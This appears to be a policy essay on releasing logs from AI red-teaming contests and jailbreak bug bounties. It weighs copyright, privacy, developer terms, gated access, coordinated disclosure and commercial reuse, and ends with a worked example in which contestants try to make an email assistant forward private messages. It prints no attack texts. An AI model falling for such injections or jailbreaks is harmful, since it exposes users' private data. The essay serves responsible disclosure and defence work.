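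Underage participants pose a similar problem. Gray Swan requires entrants to be at least 18, but neither HackAPrompt's rules nor Tensor Trust's consent form sets a minimum age. Under the GDPR, a child using an online service can consent without a parent only from age 16, or from as young as 13 in some countries. In many places a child can also cancel a contract, which puts the licence to publish in doubt. The published logs do not record ages, so nobody can find and remove children's entries afterwards.

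### What can an open licence grant?

LLMail-Inject and the SaTML contest used the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the licence notice. But organisers can license only the rights they have.

| Material in the log | Who may have rights in it | What the organiser needs |
|---|---|---|
| An attack the participant wrote | The participant, or an employer | Permission to publish it and to let others reuse it |
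| A pasted article or work email | Its author or a company | That person's or company's permission, or a legal exception |
| The model's answer | Possibly nobody, though contracts may limit its use | Terms from the developer that allow publication |
| Personal details | The person they describe | A basis in privacy law, which a copyright licence cannot supply |

Permission can be unclear even in the first row. Microsoft's rules let it include entries in a public dataset, but the published extract does not expressly let Microsoft allow others to sell them. A court might find that this permission was implied, and many attacks are probably too short or too ordinary for copyright to protect. An organiser can avoid the question by naming the licence in the rules before the contest begins.

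Organisers usually deal with pasted material by making participants responsible for it. Gray Swan's entrants had to guarantee that they owned any copyright in their entries and were not revealing an employer's secrets. AIcrowd's *Participation Terms*, from the platform that hosted HackAPrompt, require participants to declare third-party material and its licence. Such guarantees may help an organiser recover its losses from a participant, but they do not give it the real owner's permission. If a participant pastes in a newspaper article, the newspaper can still object to the organiser publishing it.

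The rights to model outputs are less certain. US courts require a human author for copyright, so an answer written entirely by a model may have no owner. OpenAI gives users whatever rights it has in an output, and Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) likewise pass on the company's rights in outputs "if any". Developers also limit the use of outputs by contract. OpenAI, for example, forbids users to develop competing models with them. An organiser who publishes answers under the MIT licence might therefore appear to allow a use that its contract with the developer prohibits.

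### What may nobody publish?

Some material is illegal to distribute even if the participants and developers agree to its release. Sexual abuse images of children are the clearest case, and in many countries this includes images made by AI. Possessing them is usually a crime too, even in a private archive. Before a challenge involving image models opens, its organiser needs a plan for reporting and removing such material.

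Whether publishing dangerous instructions is legal depends on the country and the publisher's state of mind. US federal law prohibits distributing bomb-making instructions if the distributor intends or knows that someone will use them for a violent federal crime. British terrorism law can also punish reckless distribution. A log could therefore be lawful in the country where an organiser publishes it but unlawful in one where people download it.

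Prohibiting offensive or illegal entries does not guarantee that a log contains none. LLMail-Inject's rules prohibited obscene, defamatory and illegal content. Its organisers report seeing no offensive material but say they cannot absolutely guarantee that none remains.

### What do developers allow?

Companies that sell access to models often forbid users to bypass safeguards, and the rules of contests that ask for such attacks do not always resolve the conflict. Prompt Labs invited people to trick models into writing things the models' creators had not intended, but told them not to use material that violated the terms of platforms such as OpenAI. Participants could reasonably wonder which attacks were allowed.

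*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that the threat of lawsuits and account suspensions discourages independent testing. It proposed that developers promise not to sue people or close their accounts for good-faith testing that follows disclosure rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports and a system for sending each report to every affected developer. Such a system would suit challenge logs well, since one attack can work on models from several companies.

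OpenAI and Anthropic publish disclosure policies and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow them. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard version of this promise for AI testing that other companies can adopt. Permission to test a model does not, however, include permission to publish every successful attack on it.

Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses, can be much stricter about publication. In 2025 OpenAI offered rewards for jailbreaks that got past its safeguards against biological misuse, and participants had to sign an agreement to keep all prompts, answers and findings confidential. A participant who published even their own attacks in a public log would break that agreement.

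The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in March and April 2025, were more permissive. Participants had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the contest, which gave the sponsoring developers some time to respond. After that, these rules no longer stopped participants from publishing their own attacks. Parts of a log may therefore appear online even if the organiser withholds it.

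### Who gains from volunteers' attacks?

Gandalf is free to play, and its players' prompts have become a valuable commercial asset. *Lakera Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, describes private training data from Gandalf as the difference between Lakera's detector and open-source ones. It puts the total at more than 80 million prompts from over a million players.

Lakera Guard is now a product of the security company Check Point, which lets Guard's customers delete their prompts or limit how long it keeps them. Under Lakera's 2024 policy, players in the EU can ask for personal data to be deleted, but this may not cover a prompt that no longer identifies anyone.

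Gray Swan pays prizes for attacks and also sells products based on them. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers an attack program trained on strategies from the Arena. Elsewhere on its website, the company promotes tests based on attacks by more than 23,000 people and advertises the fact that most of these attacks "haven't been published yet".

Gray Swan told participants in the 2025 agent challenge that they were directly helping laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute, and that it did not train its defences on their attacks. It now says its defence product, Cygnal, is trained on attacks that reliably work against the latest models. Those attacks could come from its own software or from other contests, so the two statements may not conflict. But its statement about training covered only defences, and participants might not have realised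 that their methods could help train an attack program that Gray Swan sells.

The prize fund for that challenge was $171,800, or about 10 cents per attack for 1.8 million attacks, and less than $3 per success. Gray Swan divided part of the fund among the first 15,000 successful attacks. In its example, 3,000 successes in the first two weeks would have earned $5 each. Participants were paid only once their prizes reached $100, though smaller sums carried over to later contests. Someone with 19 successes at $5 each and no other prizes would have had $95, and would have had to enter another contest to be paid.

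Organisers offer other rewards too. The ten most successful participants in that challenge were eligible for fast-tracked job interviews with Gray Swan and the UK institute. Gray Swan promises participants in its weekly contest, *Proving Ground*, a public track record that can lead to paid security work. Kahn reports that the relaunched Arena offers training certificates. These opportunities are valuable to people who want to enter the field, but most participants will not get a job from a contest.

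The public can also benefit from competition data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes research using such data, which the US institute published with Gray Swan, its British counterpart and several laboratories. An open log benefits more people, because participants and small companies can use it on the same terms as the organiser.

Crediting participants by name can conflict with their privacy. LLMail-Inject's rules promised no credit beyond what they described, but the organisers later listed prize winners among the paper's authors. The dataset identifies other participants only by a team code. Organisers could ask participants whether they want their names on their attacks, as long as they explain that a name on one entry may identify who submitted all of that participant's other entries.

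## Which forms of release keep the benefits and limit the harm?

An organiser can release different parts of an attack log at different times and to different readers. The table compares eight forms of release. Most logs will need more than one of them.

| Form of release | How it works | Research it still permits | Risk it lowers | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can download every record | All of it | None | Nobody |
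| Delayed publication | The organiser warns developers, then publishes later | All of it, but on older models | Attacks on models that developers fix or replace in time | Everyone, until the release |
| Removal of the strongest attacks | The organiser tests the attacks and holds back those that work best | Studies of ordinary attacks | Copying of the best attacks | Anyone testing a strong defence |
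| Gated access | Readers apply and accept conditions | All of it, for successful applicants | Casual misuse | People without credentials, time or money |
| Sharing with developers and governments | The organiser sends the log to a few chosen bodies | Repairs and official research | Leaks, since few people hold copies | Independent researchers and small companies |
| Tests on hidden data | Outsiders submit a model or defence, and the organiser returns a score | Comparisons of defences | Copying, and training on the test | Anyone studying the attacks or their authors |
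| Statistics or a taxonomy | The organiser publishes totals and describes the methods | Studies of broad trends | Copying of exact texts, and most re-identification | Anyone who wants to recount or rerun the results |
| Synthetic substitutes | A model writes artificial attacks based on the log | Training detectors and trying out software | Re-identification | Anyone studying what people actually did |

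Removing the strongest attacks can distort the results. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeeded and the organiser deletes the 40 strongest, the public file will have 10 successes in 960 attempts, or about 1% instead of 5%. The organiser can avoid this by blanking the text of those attacks but keeping their rows. The organiser also has to look for near copies, because removing one version of a reusable template achieves little if 60 other versions stay in the file.

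An organiser can go further and blank the text of every attempt, keeping the model, defence, outcome, team code and order. Researchers could still calculate the attack success rate, the team success rate and the number of tries before a first success, but they could not rerun any attacks or check whether the judge was right. If the organiser publishes only totals, researchers can do far less, because they cannot recalculate the results with a different denominator.

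Tests on hidden data, which Gray Swan offers on request, let outsiders compare defences without seeing the attacks. But a team that submits 100 versions of a defence and keeps the one with the best score has partly fitted it to the hidden attacks. The organiser can reduce this problem by limiting the number of submissions. Outsiders also have to trust the organiser with an unreleased defence.

Synthetic attacks mainly protect participants. They can still work, so the organiser has to test them like any others. The model that generates them may also copy phrases from the original log, including personal details, so the organiser should search for long matches with the log before publishing.

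### Do gates stop misuse?

Some datasets restrict access but check very little about their users. To download *JailbreakQR*, a small dataset for testing programs that judge jailbreaks, users must fill in fields for an institutional email address and an ORCID (a researcher ID), but those who lack either are instructed to write "PLACEHOLDER". Users of *RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*, which accompanies a defence against jailbreaks, have to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions.

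A criminal could pass either gate with a false name and a new email account. The gates may still put off people who are only curious. They also record who accepted the conditions and delay honest researchers very little.

Stricter screening, with a person checking each applicant's identity and plans, would stop more criminals but also exclude some independent researchers. Approved recipients could still leak the log. If each of 200 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. With five recipients, it would be 5%. Screening that admits hundreds of people may therefore do more to delay full publication than to prevent it.

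These examples show whom a gate can exclude, but not how much misuse it prevents. An organiser could collect some evidence by recording applications, refusals and waiting times, and by adding to each recipient's copy a few invented attacks unique to that copy. If one of those attacks appeared online, the organiser would know whose copy had leaked.

### Who can obtain what from 0DIN?

0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty for widely used AI models and applications. In May 2026 it began publishing its public reports as a weekly dataset with two tiers, as Thal announced in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (2026).

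Most of 0DIN's records give only the type of weakness, the affected model, the researcher's name and a summary. Records on a "small, vetted allowlist" also include the prompts that triggered the weakness, the model's answers, versions of the prompts for different industries, and rules for detecting them. 0DIN plans to add prompts to this list as they pass its review.

0DIN vets the records but not the people who read them. The dataset's CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone copy it and pass it on if they credit the source, so 0DIN can't take a prompt back after approving it for the open dataset.

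The dataset covers only a small part of what 0DIN holds. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page counts 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones (89% of the total). Access to the rest depends mostly on payment.

| Reader | What the reader can obtain |
|---|---|
| Anyone | General records of public reports, full prompts for the vetted subset, and six fixed sets of jailbreaks in PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming software |
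| User of the free plan | A dashboard, general information about reports, and packs of automated tests |
| Subscriber to a Team or Enterprise plan | Prompts and answers, system prompts leaked from commercial products, the live feed and bulk downloads |
| Developer of an affected model or application | An overview of the weakness, and the full report on request |

In June 2026, 0DIN's live threat feed had more than 800 reports and 1,300 sample prompts, according to Thal's *The 0DIN Threat Feed, Live Inside Microsoft PyRIT* (2026). 0DIN's *Export* page forbids subscribers to redistribute what they download. Multi-factor login protects subscribers' accounts, but it can't show what a subscriber intends to do with the prompts. 0DIN may vet customers when they subscribe, though its description of the service doesn't mention this.

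The free plan excludes prompts, but users might still be able to read working ones in the test packs, because an automated test has to send some kind of attack to the model.

0DIN advertises "hundreds of days of early access" for its customers. Paying customers can also get early protection in ordinary software. Under Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, the security company TrendAI may send its customers protective filters at the same time as it notifies the maker of the faulty product. But 0DIN's subscribers can get the attack itself, which is more useful for testing than a filter that blocks it and more dangerous if it leaks.

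Organisers of public challenges could copy 0DIN's record-by-record review, but its general records are a poor template for an attack log. They describe only confirmed weaknesses, so they cannot be used to calculate how often attacks fail. Some of the summaries also describe the technique, which may be enough for a skilled person or a language model to rebuild the attack. A log that included every row but left out the attack texts would be more useful to researchers and reveal less about how to carry out the attacks.

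### Private notice, a deadline, then publication

In software security, coordinated disclosure gives the maker of a product time to fix a flaw before the public learns about it. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately and sets a deadline, after which they publish the details even if the maker has done nothing. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that searches for software flaws, allows 90 days. If users get a fix within that time, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix, and otherwise it publishes at the deadline.

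A publication deadline gives a software maker a reason to act on a reported flaw. Some organisations rely on the maker's consent instead. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, usually requires the maker's agreement before publication.

AI has begun to shorten the deadlines for disclosing software flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will replace its 90-day limit with 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anthropic's reasons are that models can help write fixes, and that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy protects users for less time.

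The second reason probably applies to prompt injections too, since automated attackers and human participants have found similar methods. The first applies only partly, because a developer can quickly block one attack but may never fix prompt injection completely.

0DIN therefore has different rules for applications and models. It gives an application's maker up to 120 days to fix a flaw. It publishes a weakness in a model only once it decides that the weakness no longer materially affects mainstream models, which could take years. The rule for models protects users from copied attacks but puts little pressure on the developer. 0DIN also has a financial reason to keep reports hidden, because it sells access to them, though there is no evidence that this affects its decisions.

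Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, will generally publish a security weakness within 60 days of telling the developer. It counts a weakness as a security issue only if a specific fix is feasible, and it handles most other problems with a model's behaviour case by case. It may also withhold some attack texts so it can later check whether the developer has fixed the general problem or only blocked the examples in the report.

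An organiser could publish its findings by a fixed deadline and decide separately when to release the text of the attacks. After 60 days, for example, it could announce how often a model failed and which actions were at risk, regardless of what the developer had done. It would publish the attacks only when reruns showed that they no longer gave criminals much help.

Private notice is harder when many products share a model. Thousands of businesses may have built on the same one, and the organiser won't know who most of them are. The model's developer can warn them, but every extra recipient of the attack texts makes a leak more likely. A warning without the texts could still help. For example, a shop that learns its assistant's model is vulnerable could require a person to approve refunds until the developer has improved the model.

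### Current proposals for reporting AI flaws

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a central body through which a single report could reach everyone affected by a flaw.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, presents a tool that lets a researcher send one report to several organizations. The researcher fills in a form with as few as six required answers and chooses which developers, agencies and databases should receive it. The tool does not keep reports on a central server, because a collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers.

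The design suits a researcher reporting one flaw better than a challenge with thousands of successful attacks, because the organiser would first have to sort those attacks into families. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounties for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass harm bind participants to secrecy, and Anthropic's secrecy rule covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait, while keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak.

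One longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company at once and publish how long each took to respond. Anthropic already has a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Researchers can report these without a confidentiality agreement, tell other developers, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

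According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both could be right, since blocking a known class of attacks may be quick even if making a model resist all jailbreaks is not. A challenge organiser could therefore give developers time to block known attacks before releasing the logs, without waiting for a complete solution.

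### The case for openness

Open logs let outsiders check what organisers and developers claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade the jailbreaks they receive, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play down serious ones. An organiser that takes money from the companies it tests may have a similar incentive. If a log left out the attack texts, outsiders would have to trust the organiser's verdicts, even if the log were combined with tests on hidden data. Advocates of restriction can reply that this combination would still allow many checks.

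Small laboratories also need attack data. University groups may depend on public data, while a large developer can build its own automated attacker or sponsor a contest. Gated access could meet this need if the organiser accepts applicants without well-known employers and answers them quickly. Older public logs are a weaker substitute because they contain few attacks that work on the newest models.

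One objection to giving the successful attacks only to sponsors is that it is unfair to other companies' customers, who remain exposed while sponsors can strengthen their own models. Sponsors might reply that they pay for the prizes and need something in return. A head start of a few weeks would give them an advantage without a permanent monopoly, as long as every affected developer then received the attacks on its own models.

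### The case for restriction

Some weaknesses in models last for years, and dangerous people are looking for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models. A log of attacks that work on many models could save such a group the effort of finding attacks itself.

But the same article gives a reason to doubt how much secrecy would help. It reports that one author combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. Attackers who can do this have little need for a new log, unless its attacks work on models that resist public techniques.

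The other main argument for waiting is that publication is irreversible, which is a good reason to test attacks before publishing them. But waiting can also do permanent harm. Companies may install a vulnerable assistant because they never learned how badly its model had failed, and developers may retire the models before anyone can rerun the attacks. An organiser who decides to wait should set a date to review the decision.

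### A challenge with 100,000 attempts

Suppose the village library's contest becomes a national one. Teams make 100,000 attempts to get an email assistant to forward private messages, and the assistant runs on three models of different strength. The organisers first set aside 60 attempts that contain real personal details or dangerous instructions. They rerun each remaining attempt five times on every model. That is about 1.5 million runs, which would cost $15,000 at one cent per run. They also test the best attacks from older public datasets.

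| Model | Attempts | Successes in the contest | Success rate of the best public attacks | Success rate of the best logged attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, open-weight | 40,000 | 3,200 | 85% | 90% |
| Medium, closed | 30,000 | 900 | 20% | 60% |
| Strong, closed | 30,000 | 150 | 1% | 50% |

The log would raise an attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points against the weak model, 40 against the medium model and 49 against the strong one.

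#### Which fields?

The organisers can release a row for every attempt, even where they withhold the text.

| Field | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, task, defence and success flag | Now | If a real product uses the same secret filter, hide the filter's name until its maker has had time to respond |
| Random team code and order of attempts | Now | If the leaderboard showed finishing times, give each team a new code every day |
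| Exact times | On application | If teams had agreed to be named, publish now |
| Attack text | Depends on the attack | See the next table |
| Model's answer | At the same time as the attack text | If the answer contains private or dangerous material, never publish it |
| Account names and email addresses | Never | If a participant asks for credit, publish the name but not the address |

#### Which attacks?

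Organisers can adapt Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates a jailbreak by how much it lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily an attacker can find it.

The last question has to be used differently when deciding what to release. On this question, Anthropic gives the highest score to a technique that is already public, because attackers can use it immediately, but publishing it again would add very little harm. A powerful technique known only to one participant gets the lowest score, and publication would raise that score to the highest.

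The organisers sort the texts by the strongest model that each one broke, either in the contest or in the reruns.

| Attacks | Number | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke no model | 84,940 | Now | If an attack program learned much from them in a trial, release on application |
| Broke only the weak model | 11,000 | Now | If public attacks worked much less well on this model, release on application |
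| Broke the medium model but not the strong one | 3,600 | Later | If the developer stopped improving the model, release on application |
| Broke the strong model | 400 | On application | If automated attackers soon found the same methods, release later |
| Contains private or dangerous text | 60 | Never | If the personal details proved to be invented, treat like any other attack |

The contest recorded 4,250 successes, but when the organisers reran the texts, 15,000 broke at least one model. Some of the additional texts had failed against the strong model but worked on the weak one, while others had first failed by chance. If the organisers had published every recorded failure without rerunning it, they would have released more than 10,000 working attacks.

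The organisers can publish 95,940 texts, or about 96%, immediately. If they want to use the attacks as a benchmark, they should hold back a random half of each publishable group before publishing the rest.

For the 3,600 attacks on the medium model, the organisers notify its developer and publish the model's failure rate 60 days later. Every three months, they rerun the texts on the latest version and on other widely used models. They publish a text once its success rate on each of these models is no higher than that of the best public attacks. They should withhold a template that works on many tasks for longer than a text that works on only one, because attackers could use it in more places. If the developer abandons the model but businesses still use it, waiting for a fix makes little sense, so the organisers should let people apply for access to the texts.

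The organisers first send the 400 attacks on the strong model to all three developers, because Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on the most robust model often worked on the others. Researchers can apply for the texts or submit a defence for testing, and the organisers review every year whether to keep the texts secret. To check whether secrecy is still useful, they let an automated attacker try the same tasks without the log. If it finds half of the attack families within a day, criminals could probably find them too, and the organisers should set a publication date.

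The decision about the weak model depends on how well the attacks that are already public work. If they worked only 30% of the time instead of 85%, publishing the log would add 60 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. A delay would help only as people stopped using existing copies of the model, so in that case the organisers should give the 11,000 texts only to applicants. This would reduce the share of texts they publish immediately from 96% to 85%.
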